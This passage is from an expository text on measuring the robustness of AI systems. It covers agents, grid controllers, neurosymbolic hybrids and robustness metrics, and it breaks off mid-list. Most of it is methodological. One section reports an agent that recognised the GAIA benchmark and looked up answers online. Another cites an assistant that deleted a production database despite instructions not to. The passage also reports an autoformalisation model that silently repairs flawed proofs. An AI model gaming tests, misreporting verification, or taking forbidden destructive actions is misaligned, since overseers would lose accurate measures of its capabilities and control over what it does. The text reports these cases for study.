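Rabanser and colleagues accept that measuring consistency as well as accuracy would be redundant for an agent that always succeeds. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as A and B do. They also concede that consistency isn't always desirable, since an agent that suggests names for a product should not suggest the same ones every time.

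### Control agents and lost reward

Some agents control equipment and write no text at all. They learn by trial and error to earn a reward, and each action changes the state of the equipment and so the agent's next input. The natural way to measure their robustness is to add up the reward over a whole episode, with and without perturbations, and subtract:

lost reward = total reward without perturbations − total reward with perturbations

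Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, applied this to an agent that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated electricity grid with 14 connection points. An episode could last 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days. The perturbations changed only the measurements the agent received, not the grid itself, so the agent could act on incorrect information about the grid.

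The researchers compared three sources of false measurements. Random faults set a reading to zero or multiplied it by a random factor, and lasted half an hour on average. A second program shifted readings by up to 10% at every step, in the direction that made the agent's preferred action look worse. A third program learned by trial and error when to interfere and how. The results, averaged over 35 episodes, were:

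| Source of false measurements | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Total reward and running time, compared with undisturbed operation |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance of a new one per step | 6 | Above 90% |
| Random faults, a new one at every step | 34 | Not consistently above 90% |
| Shifts of up to 10% at every step | 2 | Above 90% |
| Trained attacker | 53 | Below 30% |

A tester who tried only random faults and small shifts would have called the agent robust. However, the trained attacker could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which may explain some of its success. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the damage came from good timing.

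The number of changed actions measures stability, but a changed action may be just as good as the original. Lost reward measures performance, though the reward may not include every cost. Under random faults, the agent earned nearly its usual reward but took many more actions, and switching equipment on a real grid often costs money. Tjhay and colleagues therefore also report the reward per action.

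The study also offers some evidence on whether early mistakes persist. In one episode with the trained attacker, the grid deviated sharply from its undisturbed course but returned to it within about 20 steps. A later, smaller deviation took about 200 steps to correct, so the size of a deviation was a poor guide to how long it lasted.

### Forbidden states

For a power grid, avoiding a blackout may matter more than the total reward. Reachability is the question of whether any sequence of permitted events can bring a system into a forbidden state.

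Suppose a power line fails if its load exceeds 100. When the sensor shows more than 80, the controller cuts the load by 10. Otherwise the load may rise by up to 5 per step. If the sensor can be wrong by at most 10, the controller may fail to act at a load of 90, which can then rise to 95. But above 90 the sensor always shows more than 80, so the controller cuts the load. A load that starts below 95 can therefore never exceed 95, and the line cannot fail. This proof covers every possible sequence of sensor errors.

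If the sensor can be wrong by 20, the line can fail. The load can rise from 80 to 105 in steps of 5 if the sensor shows 80 or less before each step. This requires four misleading readings in a row. Random faults might not produce them in years of simulation, but an attacker could produce them in twenty minutes at five minutes per step.

Tjhay and colleagues link reachability to the number of steps before the grid fails. This is a useful measurement, but not a proof. Even if the grid had survived all 35 episodes, a tester could claim with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 8% of such episodes.

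A language-model agent can encounter any web page and write any command, so nobody can list all the states it might reach. But its designers can limit what its commands can do. Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. If the assistant's account had lacked permission to delete the database, no command it issued from that account could have done so, however it interpreted its instructions.

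### Which system is under test?

A language model can't act on its own. A program around it, called a harness or scaffold, presents the task, runs the tools and controls how much of the history the model receives. The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses.

Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that other harnesses could produce quite different reliability results. In a hypothetical case, a model could complete 60% of its tasks in one harness and 90% in another.

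A tester can treat the harness as part of the system or as a condition under which the system is tested. If it is part of the system, there are two systems, each with its own baseline, and the 30-point difference between them doesn't measure the robustness of either. If it is a condition, the model loses 30 points when moved from the better harness to the other, so it is not robust to that change. Both choices are reasonable, but the tester has to choose before testing. Someone who measures a baseline in one harness and then tests reworded tasks in the other can't tell whether the harness or the rewording caused the loss.

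Faults in a harness can also look like faults in a model. When Rabanser and colleagues audited their harness for GAIA, they found that the agent had failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. Correcting such a fault changes every accuracy figure and therefore the baseline for any robustness claim.

A language model's behavior may change when its provider moves it to other hardware, even if the model and its harness stay the same. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft warns that a different technology stack or numerical precision can affect a neural network's robustness, and recommends checking after such a change that the network still meets its thresholds. Customers who use a model over the internet may not know that anything has changed, so a robustness claim for such a system should state the model version, harness, settings and test date.

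### Models that recognise a test

If a language model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, a test measures only how it performs when it detects that it is being tested. It could perform better or worse in ordinary use, and rewording the questions won't reveal the difference if the model detects the reworded test too.

The recent audit of the GAIA harness found that some tasks came with files whose paths contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell that it was taking a well-known test. Princeton reports that in many cases the agent went straight to a website known to host a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answers. The agent could also open a file that contained the correct answer to its task. The researchers removed the name and the answers and blocked access to the common copies of the benchmark.

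An agent that looks up a test's answers online can seem robust to rewording, faults and changed formats, because none of these changes the answers it finds. In ordinary use no website lists the answers, so the scores would overstate both its accuracy and its robustness. The finding doesn't show that agents behave more carefully when they recognise a test, which would be a separate effect. Blocking websites doesn't help if a model memorised the questions during training. A tester can check for both lookup and memorisation by writing new tasks of the same kind, keeping them off the internet, and comparing scores on the new and original tasks.

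## Robustness of systems that combine learning and rules

Suppose the bank still receives paper forms. A neural network could read the income, past defaults and months in work from a scan and pass them to System R. The three rules work as before, but they now depend on a network that can mistake a 3 for an 8. Researchers call such a hybrid system neurosymbolic. Its robustness depends on how its parts are connected as well as on how good each part is.

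### How the parts are connected

In the bank's arrangement, a network turns raw input into facts and a reasoner draws conclusions from them. The network can instead pass on probabilities. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and the two are independent. The car may go only if neither is present. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the reasoner gives "stop" a probability of 0.92.

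Rules can also guide a network's training. The semantic loss adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to facts consistent with both the rules and the correct answer. In the car example, the penalty is 0.08 if the correct answer is "stop" and 2.5 if it is "go". After training, the network runs without the rules, and Marconato and colleagues point out that its outputs may break them, particularly on unfamiliar inputs.

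A safety shield, by contrast, applies its rules every time the system runs. It can replace unsafe actions after the learned controller chooses them or, as Renkhoff and colleagues explain, remove them beforehand so that the controller chooses only among safe ones. Either way, the shield needs accurate information, so a shield that forbids driving towards pedestrians will still let the car continue if the camera misses one.

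In a more recent arrangement, a language model translates a problem from ordinary language into formal notation (autoformalisation), and a solver or theorem prover works out the answer.

### From single facts to conclusions

Suppose a conclusion needs ten facts, the network reads each correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. The probability that all ten facts are right is then 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If poor lighting lowers the accuracy per fact to 95%, that probability falls to 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so a 3-point drop in the network's accuracy causes a 22-point drop in the whole system's.

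The result is very different if the conclusion needs only two of three facts to be right, as in a majority vote among three sensors. If each fact is right with probability p, at least two are right with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is 99.9% when p is 98% and 99.3% when p is 95%, so the same fall in p lowers the system's accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Both calculations assume independence, which often fails in practice, because a dirty lens or a badly printed form can spoil several facts at once. With 95% accuracy per fact, the system's accuracy could be:

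| Pattern of errors | All ten facts needed | Two of three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 99.3% |
| All facts wrong at the same time | 95% | 95% |
| Least favourable pattern | 50% | 92.5% |

When errors coincide, a system that needs every fact to be correct fails in fewer cases, so it does worst when no two errors ever coincide. A majority vote among three sensors does worst when errors always come in pairs. An engineer who tests the sensors separately and assumes their errors are independent would expect the vote to fail in about 7 of 1,000 cases, but a shared cause could make it fail in 50 or more.

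A wrong fact doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. If the network reads an income of 52,000 as 57,000, System R makes the same decision. Two errors can also cancel out, as when a program reads 4 and 5 as 3 and 6 and still gets the correct sum of 9. A tester therefore has to perturb the input and score the complete system's final conclusions.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Training can make such cancelling errors systematic. Developers usually train a hybrid system only on final answers, because labelling every intermediate fact is expensive. The network may then learn a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues define this informally as accurate answers that follow the rules but depend on wrongly learned symbols.

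In a standard test problem, a network must learn to read handwritten digits when given only the sums of pairs. Suppose the training data contain just two pairs, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would be right. Sixty assignments of digits to the four images fit the sums (ten for the first pair times six for the second), and only one is correct. With the wrong assignment above, the system would add a 4 and a 2 and get 7 instead of 6.

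More varied data solve this problem. If the developer adds the pair 4 and 2 with the sum 6, only six assignments remain, and a pair of 4s with the sum 8 leaves only the correct one.

Some shortcuts remain however much data the network is trained on. The car's rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so a network that confuses the two stops the car at exactly the same images as a correct network would. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules. It also constructs a case in which shortcuts persist through longer cycles of symbols, each taking the meaning of the next.

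Accuracy under typical conditions can't reveal the confusion, because the correct and the faulty car always make the same decision. The difference appears when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the ambulance will drive on when people are in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops when the network outputs "pedestrian" would not help, because it doesn't show that the network identifies pedestrians correctly.

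A tester can look for shortcuts by labelling the intermediate facts in a sample of cases and comparing them with the network's symbols. Developers can also train the network on such labels, or on several tasks at once. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a design based on prototypes. Marconato and colleagues still consider preventing shortcuts without costly labelling an open problem. They report many shortcuts in research benchmarks but say it is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications. They also note that a shortcut does no harm if users need only accurate answers to the original task.

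### The same network with and without rules

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) tests whether adding logic to a neural network makes the system more robust. The researchers used Scallop, a programming language for rules that are differentiable, meaning that a training program can calculate how a small change in the network's output would affect the final answer. To save computation, Scallop considers only the k most likely ways of reaching each conclusion. They compared each hybrid with a purely neural system that had the same basic network but had to learn the reasoning as well.

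The attacker knew both the network and the rules. For most image tasks, the attacker could change every number in an image by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, with much smaller limits for leaves and speech. Richards and colleagues report the share of accuracy that each system lost. Converted into remaining accuracy, the results for k = 3 are:

| Task | Neural, no attack | Hybrid, no attack | Neural, attacked | Hybrid, attacked |
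|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three handwritten digits | 98% | 98% | 80% | 91% |
| Add five handwritten digits | 28% | 96% | 0.3% | 86% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 98% | 98% | 67% | 89% |
| Classify CIFAR-10 photographs | 77% | 71% | 2% | 4% |
| Identify leaves | 86% | 82% | 35% | 24% |
| Decide whether a path joins two dots | 73% | 73% | 21% | 1% |
| Recognise single spoken words | 86% | 85% | 29% | 11% |

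The counting task is the best evidence for hybrids, because both systems started from the same accuracy. The rules also helped on that task against blur, fog and other corruptions, under which the neural system lost 28% of its accuracy and the hybrid lost about 14%. The sum of five digits is weaker evidence, because the neural system never learned the task. The result shows that the rules made the task learnable, but it is little evidence of what they add to a system that already works.

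The hybrid's accuracy on sums is close to what independent errors in reading digits would produce. If it read each digit correctly 99.3% of the time, it should get 98.6% of sums of two digits right, 97.9% of sums of three and 96.5% of sums of five. With k = 3, the measured accuracies were 98.6%, 97.8% and 96.3%.

For CIFAR-10, the rules described ten classes using eleven features, such as wheels, feathers and antlers. The hybrid was less accurate than the neural system, and the accuracy of both collapsed under attack. The choice of features may partly explain these results. Richards and colleagues used as few as they could, so a cat differs from a dog only in having retractable claws, and a deer from a horse only in having antlers. Misreading a single feature can change the answer, and claws are often invisible in a small photograph.

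On leaves and spoken words, attacks did more damage to the hybrid than to the neural system for every value of k. The speech hybrid's one advantage was a smaller gap in accuracy between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers when k = 20, at 2.6 points compared with 6.5 for the neural system. With k = 3, the hybrid's gap was 11.2 points.

In the task with two dots, the network was supposed to report which pixels were dots and which were connected, and the rules then looked for a path. When the researchers plotted these reports, they found that the network had learned to switch a single dot on or off at the same place in every image. With this reasoning shortcut, the hybrid matched the neural system's accuracy, but it lost nearly all of that accuracy under attack. One task isn't enough to establish that shortcuts generally make systems easier to attack. It does show a practical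 advantage of hybrids, since the researchers could see the fault by inspecting the symbols, which a purely neural system doesn't have.

The favourable results warrant some caution. The attacks followed gradients through the rules, so gradient masking may make the hybrids look stronger than they are. The limit of 0.03 is also low for handwritten digits, where researchers commonly allow 0.3. Richards and colleagues note that they examined only some of the available methods, mostly on academic datasets.

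### Damaged training data

Rules can partly replace training data. With 5% of the usual data, Richards and colleagues' hybrid got 92% of three-digit sums right, while the neural system got 18%. On CIFAR-10, however, the hybrid did worse than the neural system even with little data (30% against 41%).

Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques*, proposed a metric for this kind of robustness. Knowledge injection means building rules into a network's structure or training. The researchers damage the training data D in n different ways, train a new network each time, and calculate

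ρ = (1/n) · Σ ‖ΔD‖ · π(N′, D′) / π(N, D)

Here N is the network trained on the original data, N′ is the one trained on the damaged data D′, and π is a performance measure such as accuracy. ‖ΔD‖ is the size of the damage, which the researchers estimate with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The robustness gain R is ρ with injected rules divided by ρ without them, so a value above 1 means the rules made training more robust.

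Suppose a network's accuracy falls from 90% to 81% under damage of size 1 and to 45% under damage of size 4. Then ρ is (1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.45. If the accuracy of a network with injected rules falls from 90% to 81% and 54% under the same damage, its ρ is 1.65 and R is 1.65 / 1.45 = 1.14. The weights give a network more credit for withstanding severe damage, but a tester can also raise ρ by adding more severe damage to the set, so ρ is meaningless on its own. R avoids this problem if both networks face the same damage.

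R has the same weakness as other ratios to a baseline. If the rules raised accuracy on undamaged data from 90% to 95% and left it at 81% and 45% on damaged data, R would be 0.95. By this metric, the rules would appear harmful even though the network is never less accurate with them.

Rafanelli and colleagues tested three injection methods on data about breast cancer, DNA sequences and incomes. They deleted examples, added noise or changed labels at random, and repeated each experiment 30 times. R was above 1 in six of nine cases with deleted examples, three of nine with noise and four of nine with changed labels. The researchers conclude that rules help most when data are missing. But 24 of the 27 values lie within 5% of 1, and only five of the 27 comparisons of average accuracy were statistically significant. In one of those five, accuracy was lower with the rules.

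The largest gain and the largest loss both came from KBANN, a method that builds the whole network out of rules. When the researchers changed 90% of the labels in the DNA data, KBANN kept almost 70% accuracy while the other networks fell to about 20%, and its R was 1.67. When they deleted examples from the same data, its R was 0.84. Rafanelli and colleagues explain that the DNA rules were good for only one of the three classes. A network that keeps its rules seems well protected against bad labels, but it needs enough data to make up for what the rules lack.

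### Language models that write for a solver

Since extra premises never remove a conclusion in classical logic, a theorem prover should be immune to distracting sentences, but it sees only what the language model has translated. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested seven models on questions about whether a conclusion follows from a short text. The models either reasoned step by step in ordinary language or translated the text for a prover. The researchers then added irrelevant sentences or negated a premise, so that a text might state that all men are immortal. The strongest model, GPT-4o-mini, scored:

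| Change to the text | Step by step | Translation and prover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 84% |
| Added facts from an encyclopedia | 80% | 82% |
| Added logical statements ("All dresses are clothes") | 81% | 73% |
| Added tautologies ("True is not false") | 82% | 79% |
| Negated premise | 68% | 64% |

The prover gave this model a small advantage on the original texts but a disadvantage of 8 points when the added sentences resembled logic. The model tried to translate those sentences too, and often broke the rules of the notation. If the prover couldn't read a translation, the researchers substituted a random answer. The three weakest models produced readable translations for between 4% and 37% of the questions. Even if all the readable translations were flawless, a model at 37% would have an overall accuracy of only 68.5%. Accuracy on the readable translations was mostly higher than with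 step-by-step reasoning, so a system that fell back on step-by-step reasoning instead of guessing would have done better.

Negated premises did not cause more unreadable translations, so Hoppe and colleagues infer that the models wrote valid formulas with the wrong meaning. The prover uses only the formulas it is given, but the model that translates for it has learned from many texts in which men are mortal. Error messages helped the models correct their notation but did not consistently improve their answers.

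These models are old, but newer research has found related faults in systems that translate mathematics. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) tested two models and found that rewording a statement could change both the meaning of the translation and whether it was valid. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tested seven models that translate whole proofs into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Rewording a correct proof made translation quality unstable. When the researchers changed a detail of a proof, the models often restored the original content instead of translating the change.

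*FaithformBench* (2026) inserts errors into mathematical reasoning and examines whether they survive translation. Of the four specialised models it compares, Goedel was the most likely to correct errors silently. When a simple program, rather than a language model, inserted the errors, a further 9 to 11 percentage points of Goedel's results on the three harder datasets moved from "refuted" to "proved". The paper attributes this to formulaic errors being easier for a strong model to detect and repair.

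Silent repair is a serious fault in a system meant to check somebody's reasoning. A student could submit a flawed proof and receive a certificate for a sound one she didn't write, even though the checker made no mistake. A high share of accepted proofs is therefore weak evidence that such a system works. A better test is to insert known errors and count how many the system still rejects.

### Are hybrid systems more robust?

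The claim is hard to assess partly because researchers mean different things by "robustness". Agiollo and Omicini, in *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, found no agreed definition of it for hybrid systems. Many studies use the word to mean good performance on complex or unfamiliar inputs, but a system can do well on those and still fail when an input changes slightly.

Some hybrid designs guarantee that every output complies with the rules, which ordinary networks do not. The evidence that hybrids perform better under changed conditions is much narrower, and comes mainly from tasks such as addition and counting, where people can write down the exact rule and the network can identify the facts reliably. In Richards and colleagues' other tasks, the rules described the world only roughly or the network learned the wrong symbols, and the hybrids were usually either no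 more robust than purely learned systems or clearly less robust. The evidence therefore does not support the general claim that hybrids are more robust.

Most of these comparisons also give the hybrid correct rules and never change them. A bank that built System R's 12-month rule into a learned model would be using an outdated rule in the next recession. Agiollo and Omicini recommend testing hybrids with flawed knowledge, and also with rules that are worded differently but logically equivalent. Rewording should make no difference, but it can with training methods that translate rules into fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Marconato and colleagues note that equivalent rules can then produce different formulas. For example, if "and" means multiplication and "red light" has a degree of truth of 0.9, then "red light and red light" has a degree of truth of 0.81. A programmer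 who simplified the rules without changing their logic could therefore train a different network.

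## Can one metric assess every type of system?

A bank choosing between hand-written rules, a classifier and a hybrid of the two would like a single number for the robustness of each. The argument that no such number can serve all three has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A robustness metric has to fix a performance measure, a condition set, a size for each perturbation and a way to combine the results.
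2. The type of system limits which of these choices make sense.
3. No set of choices both makes sense and is informative for every type.
4. One metric therefore assesses some types of system worse than others.

### What a metric has to fix

Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can observe robustness or fairness directly. People infer robustness from things they can observe, such as accuracy on a set of blurred images, so any metric depends on assumptions about which observations matter. Roth and colleagues therefore call such metrics imperfect proxies that capture isolated aspects of a requirement. They add that the EU's AI Act implicitly assumes that every requirement has at least one metric that measures it accurately.

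A metric does not always have to fix a size for each perturbation. When the metric is the minimal perturbation, the size is the result, and a failure rate from actual operation includes whatever perturbations happen to occur. But a minimal perturbation must still be measured on some scale, such as straight-line distance, and a failure rate must be stated for a particular time and place, because a delivery robot's failure rate over a summer in Seville is a poor guide to its failure rate over a winter in Oslo.

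The choice of performance measure can by itself decide which of two systems looks more robust. Suppose that one field is missing in 200 of the bank's 1,000 applications. This time, System R's programmers have told it to withhold a decision when a field is blank, while System C decides every application. The invented results are:

| | R, complete forms | R, 200 forms with a gap | C, complete forms | C, 200 forms with a gap |
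|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 900 | 720 | 930 | 810 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 80 | 70 | 190 |
| Withheld decisions | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

C looks more robust if we count correct decisions, because it loses 12 points and R loses 18. R looks more robust if we count wrong decisions, which fall from 100 to 80 for R and rise from 70 to 190 for C. Both counts are legitimate. A bank that has promised every applicant an automatic answer within the hour will care about correct decisions, while a bank with loan officers available to handle the withheld cases may care more about wrong ones.

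The example shows that the ranking of two systems can depend on the metric even when nobody disputes the facts, but not that the difference between rules and learned parameters causes the reversal. If neither system withholds decisions, every decision that isn't correct is wrong, so the two counts must rank the systems the same way. R's programmers could have made it refuse all 200 incomplete applications. If 120 of those applicants deserved refusal, R would make 840 correct decisions and 160 wrong ones. On either count, R would lose 6 points and C would lose 12.

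C's programmers could also make C withhold decisions on incomplete forms. If C stayed 93% accurate on the other 800, R would do slightly better on both measures. The reversal therefore comes from a decision about blank fields that programmers can make for either system. The type of system has some influence, because an inference engine returns nothing by default when no rule matches, whereas a classifier will usually produce a score for anything it can read.

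### How far the type of system limits the choice

The claim that a system's type limits the choice of metric is easiest to defend for metrics that depend on a system's internal workings. A metric based on gradients gives every decision tree a perfect score. R has no training data, so its performance on new data can't be compared with its performance on training data, and a test that deletes a tenth of a system's rules can't be run on C, which has none. A rule engine without randomness produces the same result in every run, so its pass^k always equals its average success and adds no information.

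Metrics that use only inputs and outputs avoid most of these problems. A tester can blank the same fields on the same forms, give the forms to R and C, and count the decisions. Their limits come mainly from the data. Tamponi and colleagues note that testers can perturb images with noise, blur or weather effects, and text by changing characters, words or sentences. A limit of 8 brightness steps out of 255 is meaningless for a loan form, whether rules or a neural network process it. The type of system and the type of data are hard to separate in practice, though, because hardly anyone writes rules for raw pixels.

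The third premise is the hardest to establish, because a list of unsuitable metrics can't prove that no suitable one exists. It also depends on what "informative" means, but an informative metric should at least give different scores to systems that differ in robustness. A metric that passes a system only if it maintains its performance under all circumstances makes sense for every type but is informative for none, because every system fails. Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task shows a further difficulty within a single type, since a classifier that resists one kind of perturbation in that task must be vulnerable to another. An accurate score for one kind can therefore mislead a buyer who faces the other.

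The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because a metric could be equally useless for every type of system. The argument must also assume that the metric is informative for at least one type, which anyone who proposes a metric presumably believes.

A larger difficulty is that "one metric" has two meanings. It can mean a complete test procedure, with the same performance measure, perturbations and perturbation sizes for every system. In that sense the conclusion is convincing, because no single procedure could be carried out on loan rules, a theorem prover and a robot arm. But it can also mean a common formula that a tester fills in for each system. Four formulas of this kind are worth examining.

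### Relative performance drop

The relative drop is a percentage, so it has no units. Measured by correct decisions, R loses 20% of its baseline in the missing-field test (18 out of 90) and C loses 13% (12 out of 93). In principle, a tester can also calculate the relative drop for a translation program or a robot.

One objection is that a percentage drop means little unless the performance measure has a natural zero, which accuracy has but rewards often lack. Suppose a control agent's total reward falls from 10 to −5 under some disturbance, a relative drop of 150%. If its designers had added 100 points to the reward for every episode, the same behavior would still earn the most reward, but the total would fall from 110 to 95, a drop of only 14%.

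Jensen and colleagues raise the other objection, that some changes make a task harder even for an optimal system. A tester could instead compare each system with the best performance possible under the changed conditions, but for most realistic tasks nobody knows what that is. The relative drop is therefore a reasonable way to compare systems that do the same task under the same change. If a medical classifier loses 10% on a new scanner and a legal chatbot loses 15% when people misspell their questions, the figures don't show which is more robust.

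### Degradation curves

A degradation curve plots a system's performance against damage. Drawing one doesn't require knowledge of the system's internals, so a tester could draw one for a neural network as easily as Groot and colleagues did for a knowledge-based system.

The vertical axis has the same problems as any performance measure, and the horizontal axis adds another. Its scale partly determines whether the curve has a cliff. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 90% on clean images and falls by 10 points for each extra unit in the standard deviation of the noise. Plotted against the standard deviation, this is a straight line. Another engineer might measure the same noise by its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

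| Standard deviation | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 9 | 60% |
| 4 | 16 | 50% |

When plotted against the variance, the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens out. Both scales are valid, so whether a system appears to degrade gracefully can depend partly on the choice of scale.

When two systems are tested under the same kind of damage, changing the scale used to measure that damage doesn't affect how they compare. If one system is more accurate than the other at every noise level, its curve is higher on any scale. If the curves cross, evaluators have to decide which noise levels matter. When the systems face different kinds of damage, such as blurred photographs and deleted axioms, no scale makes their curves comparable.

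### Probability of failure in operation

A failure probability applies to anything that can fail, and engineers already use it for bridges and aircraft. Applying it to the loan systems requires a definition of failure. If only wrong decisions count, R fails on 8% of the applications in the missing-field test and C on 19%. If withheld decisions count too, R fails on 28%. Using a failure probability therefore doesn't settle the disagreement about the performance measure, because the result depends on the same choice of what to count.

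A single failure probability also merges ordinary errors with losses caused by changed conditions. Suppose one camera system fails on 5% of images in all weathers. Another fails on 1% of images in dry weather and on 50% in storms, and storms account for 8% of its images. Its overall failure probability is

0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 50% = 4.9%

The two systems have almost the same overall figure, but one performs the same in all conditions and the other is nearly useless in a storm. A shipping company that sails mainly in storms would want the first system but couldn't identify it from the overall figure. Reporting the probability separately for each condition solves this problem, but the tester then has to choose the conditions.

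The tester also needs to know how often each condition will occur, which makes the metric unsuitable when an opponent chooses the condition.

### Expected cost of failure

Expected cost extends failure probability by letting failures differ in seriousness. If P(c) is the probability of condition c, P(o | c) the probability of outcome o under that condition, and k(o) the cost of the outcome, then

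expected cost = Σ over c of P(c) · Σ over o of P(o | c) · k(o)

This formula explains the disagreement about R and C. Let a correct decision cost nothing, a wrong one cost 1, and a withheld one cost h. The total costs for 1,000 applications are:

| | Complete forms | 200 forms with a gap | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| System R | 100 | 80 + 200h | 200h − 20 |
| System C | 70 | 190 | 120 |

Counting correct decisions sets h at 1, which treats a withheld decision as being as bad as a wrong one. Counting wrong decisions sets h at 0. R is more robust than C if h is below 0.7, because its total penalty then increases less. But R's total penalty on the incomplete forms is lower than C's only if h is below 0.55. If h is 0.6, for example, R is more robust (its penalty increases by 100, against 120 for C), but its total penalty on those forms is slightly higher (200 against 190).

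The bank can estimate h, but the estimate depends on whose interests it counts. A withheld decision may mean a ten-minute phone call for the bank, while the applicant loses the flat she was about to buy. A wrong refusal may lose the bank only some interest, and the applicant may never learn that it was wrong. Two people can therefore agree on every probability in the formula and still rank the systems differently, because they stand to lose different things.

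Expected cost also treats one loss of a million euros as equivalent to a million losses of one euro. If the single large loss would bankrupt a bank, the bank has good reason to add a limit on the worst case. Calculating expected cost, like calculating failure probability, also requires knowing how often each condition occurs.

### What survives as a common form

Expected cost is the most widely applicable of the four metrics because it can include withheld answers, errors of unequal severity and ordinary failure rates. It measures robustness rather than overall quality only if it is calculated for each condition and compared with the baseline. Failure probability is enough when all failures are about equally serious. Degradation curves and relative drops are useful for systems that do the same task and face the same damage.

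Each of these is a form that somebody has to complete. For expected cost, the entries might look like this:

| | Loan rules | Tumour classifier | Travel-booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly outcomes | Wrong or withheld decision | Missed tumour, false alarm | Wrong booking, no booking |
| Conditions | Blank fields, recession | New scanner, different patients | Reworded requests, website faults |
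| Source of probabilities | Past applications | Scans from several hospitals | Repeated runs of the same requests |

The common form makes the entries easier to inspect, and it lets a company compare risks across its own systems if it is willing to price them all in one currency. But the resulting figures don't measure a single property, as two weights do. If the travel agent's faults cost 2,000 euros a year and the classifier's cost 200,000, the difference may come more from the price assigned to a missed tumour than from the design of either program.

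A metric that everyone adopts also becomes a target. Roth and colleagues call it "specification overfitting" when a system improves on a specified metric at the expense of its main task or of the requirement behind the metric. For example, a supplier could eliminate wrong loan decisions by making R withhold every decision. Roth and colleagues examined 74 papers that measure an additional requirement such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them, researchers also tried to improve the metric, but only 48 papers studied how this affected other metrics, and 59 gave no recommendation on how developers should use the results. The selection favoured highly cited papers from major conferences, so these shares may not hold for industry, but they do suggest caution about giving developers a single number to maximise.

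### Type, task or data?

Robustness metrics differ within a type of system as well as between types. According to Tamponi and colleagues, a robustness test depends on the use case, the data and the model. Resistance to deliberate attacks, for instance, is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus, even if both use neural networks.

Their main evidence is a comparison of two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images:

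| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue on slides | Chest X-rays |
| Source of training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Perturbation | Six kinds of deliberate attack | A change to patients in the United States |
| Robustness metric | AUROC before and after, plus the attacks' success rate | AUROC before and after |

AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Both systems are convolutional networks that look for disease in images, yet the researchers tested them in very different ways. Tamponi and colleagues attribute this to the settings, since manipulation is a plausible risk in digital pathology, while the X-ray model is more likely to be used on a different population.

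The comparison is good evidence that test conditions can differ between systems of the same type. It is weaker evidence that the metric must differ, because both studies compared AUROC before and after a change. It also doesn't show that each system needed only one kind of test. The kidney model's test images came from Aachen rather than from its training collection, so its test also involved a change of source. A hospital that bought either model would be wise to test it against attacks and on new populations.

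By contrast, R and C are different types of system with the same task and data. The bank could use the same performance measure and the same blank fields for both, and the results were informative. In this case, the type of system made little difference to what the bank should measure but more to what it could prove, because exact verification is easy for R's three checks but may be infeasible for C if C is a large neural network.

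The four choices therefore seem to depend mainly on different things. The task and the harm done by each kind of error largely determine the performance measure. The data determine how to express the size of a perturbation. The environment determines most of the condition set, though the type of system adds a few conditions, such as outdated rules or rounded parameters. Whether to report an average or a worst case depends on the stakes and on whether anyone wants the system to fail. The type matters most for the method of calculation and the strength of the evidence.

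This weakens the second premise as an explanation but doesn't weaken the conclusion. If task and data matter as well as type, a single metric is even less likely to suit every system. The same reasoning counts against using one metric for all symbolic systems and another for all learned ones. For example, a plant-identification program and a timetable solver are both symbolic but share very little that a tester could perturb.

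### Merging many tests into one ranking

A tester who accepts that one metric isn't enough may run many tests and combine the results. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only each test's ranking of the models.

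For benchmarks that use only rankings, Zhang and Hardt adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tests and three models, no method of merging can satisfy all of these conditions:

- No single test always decides the result.
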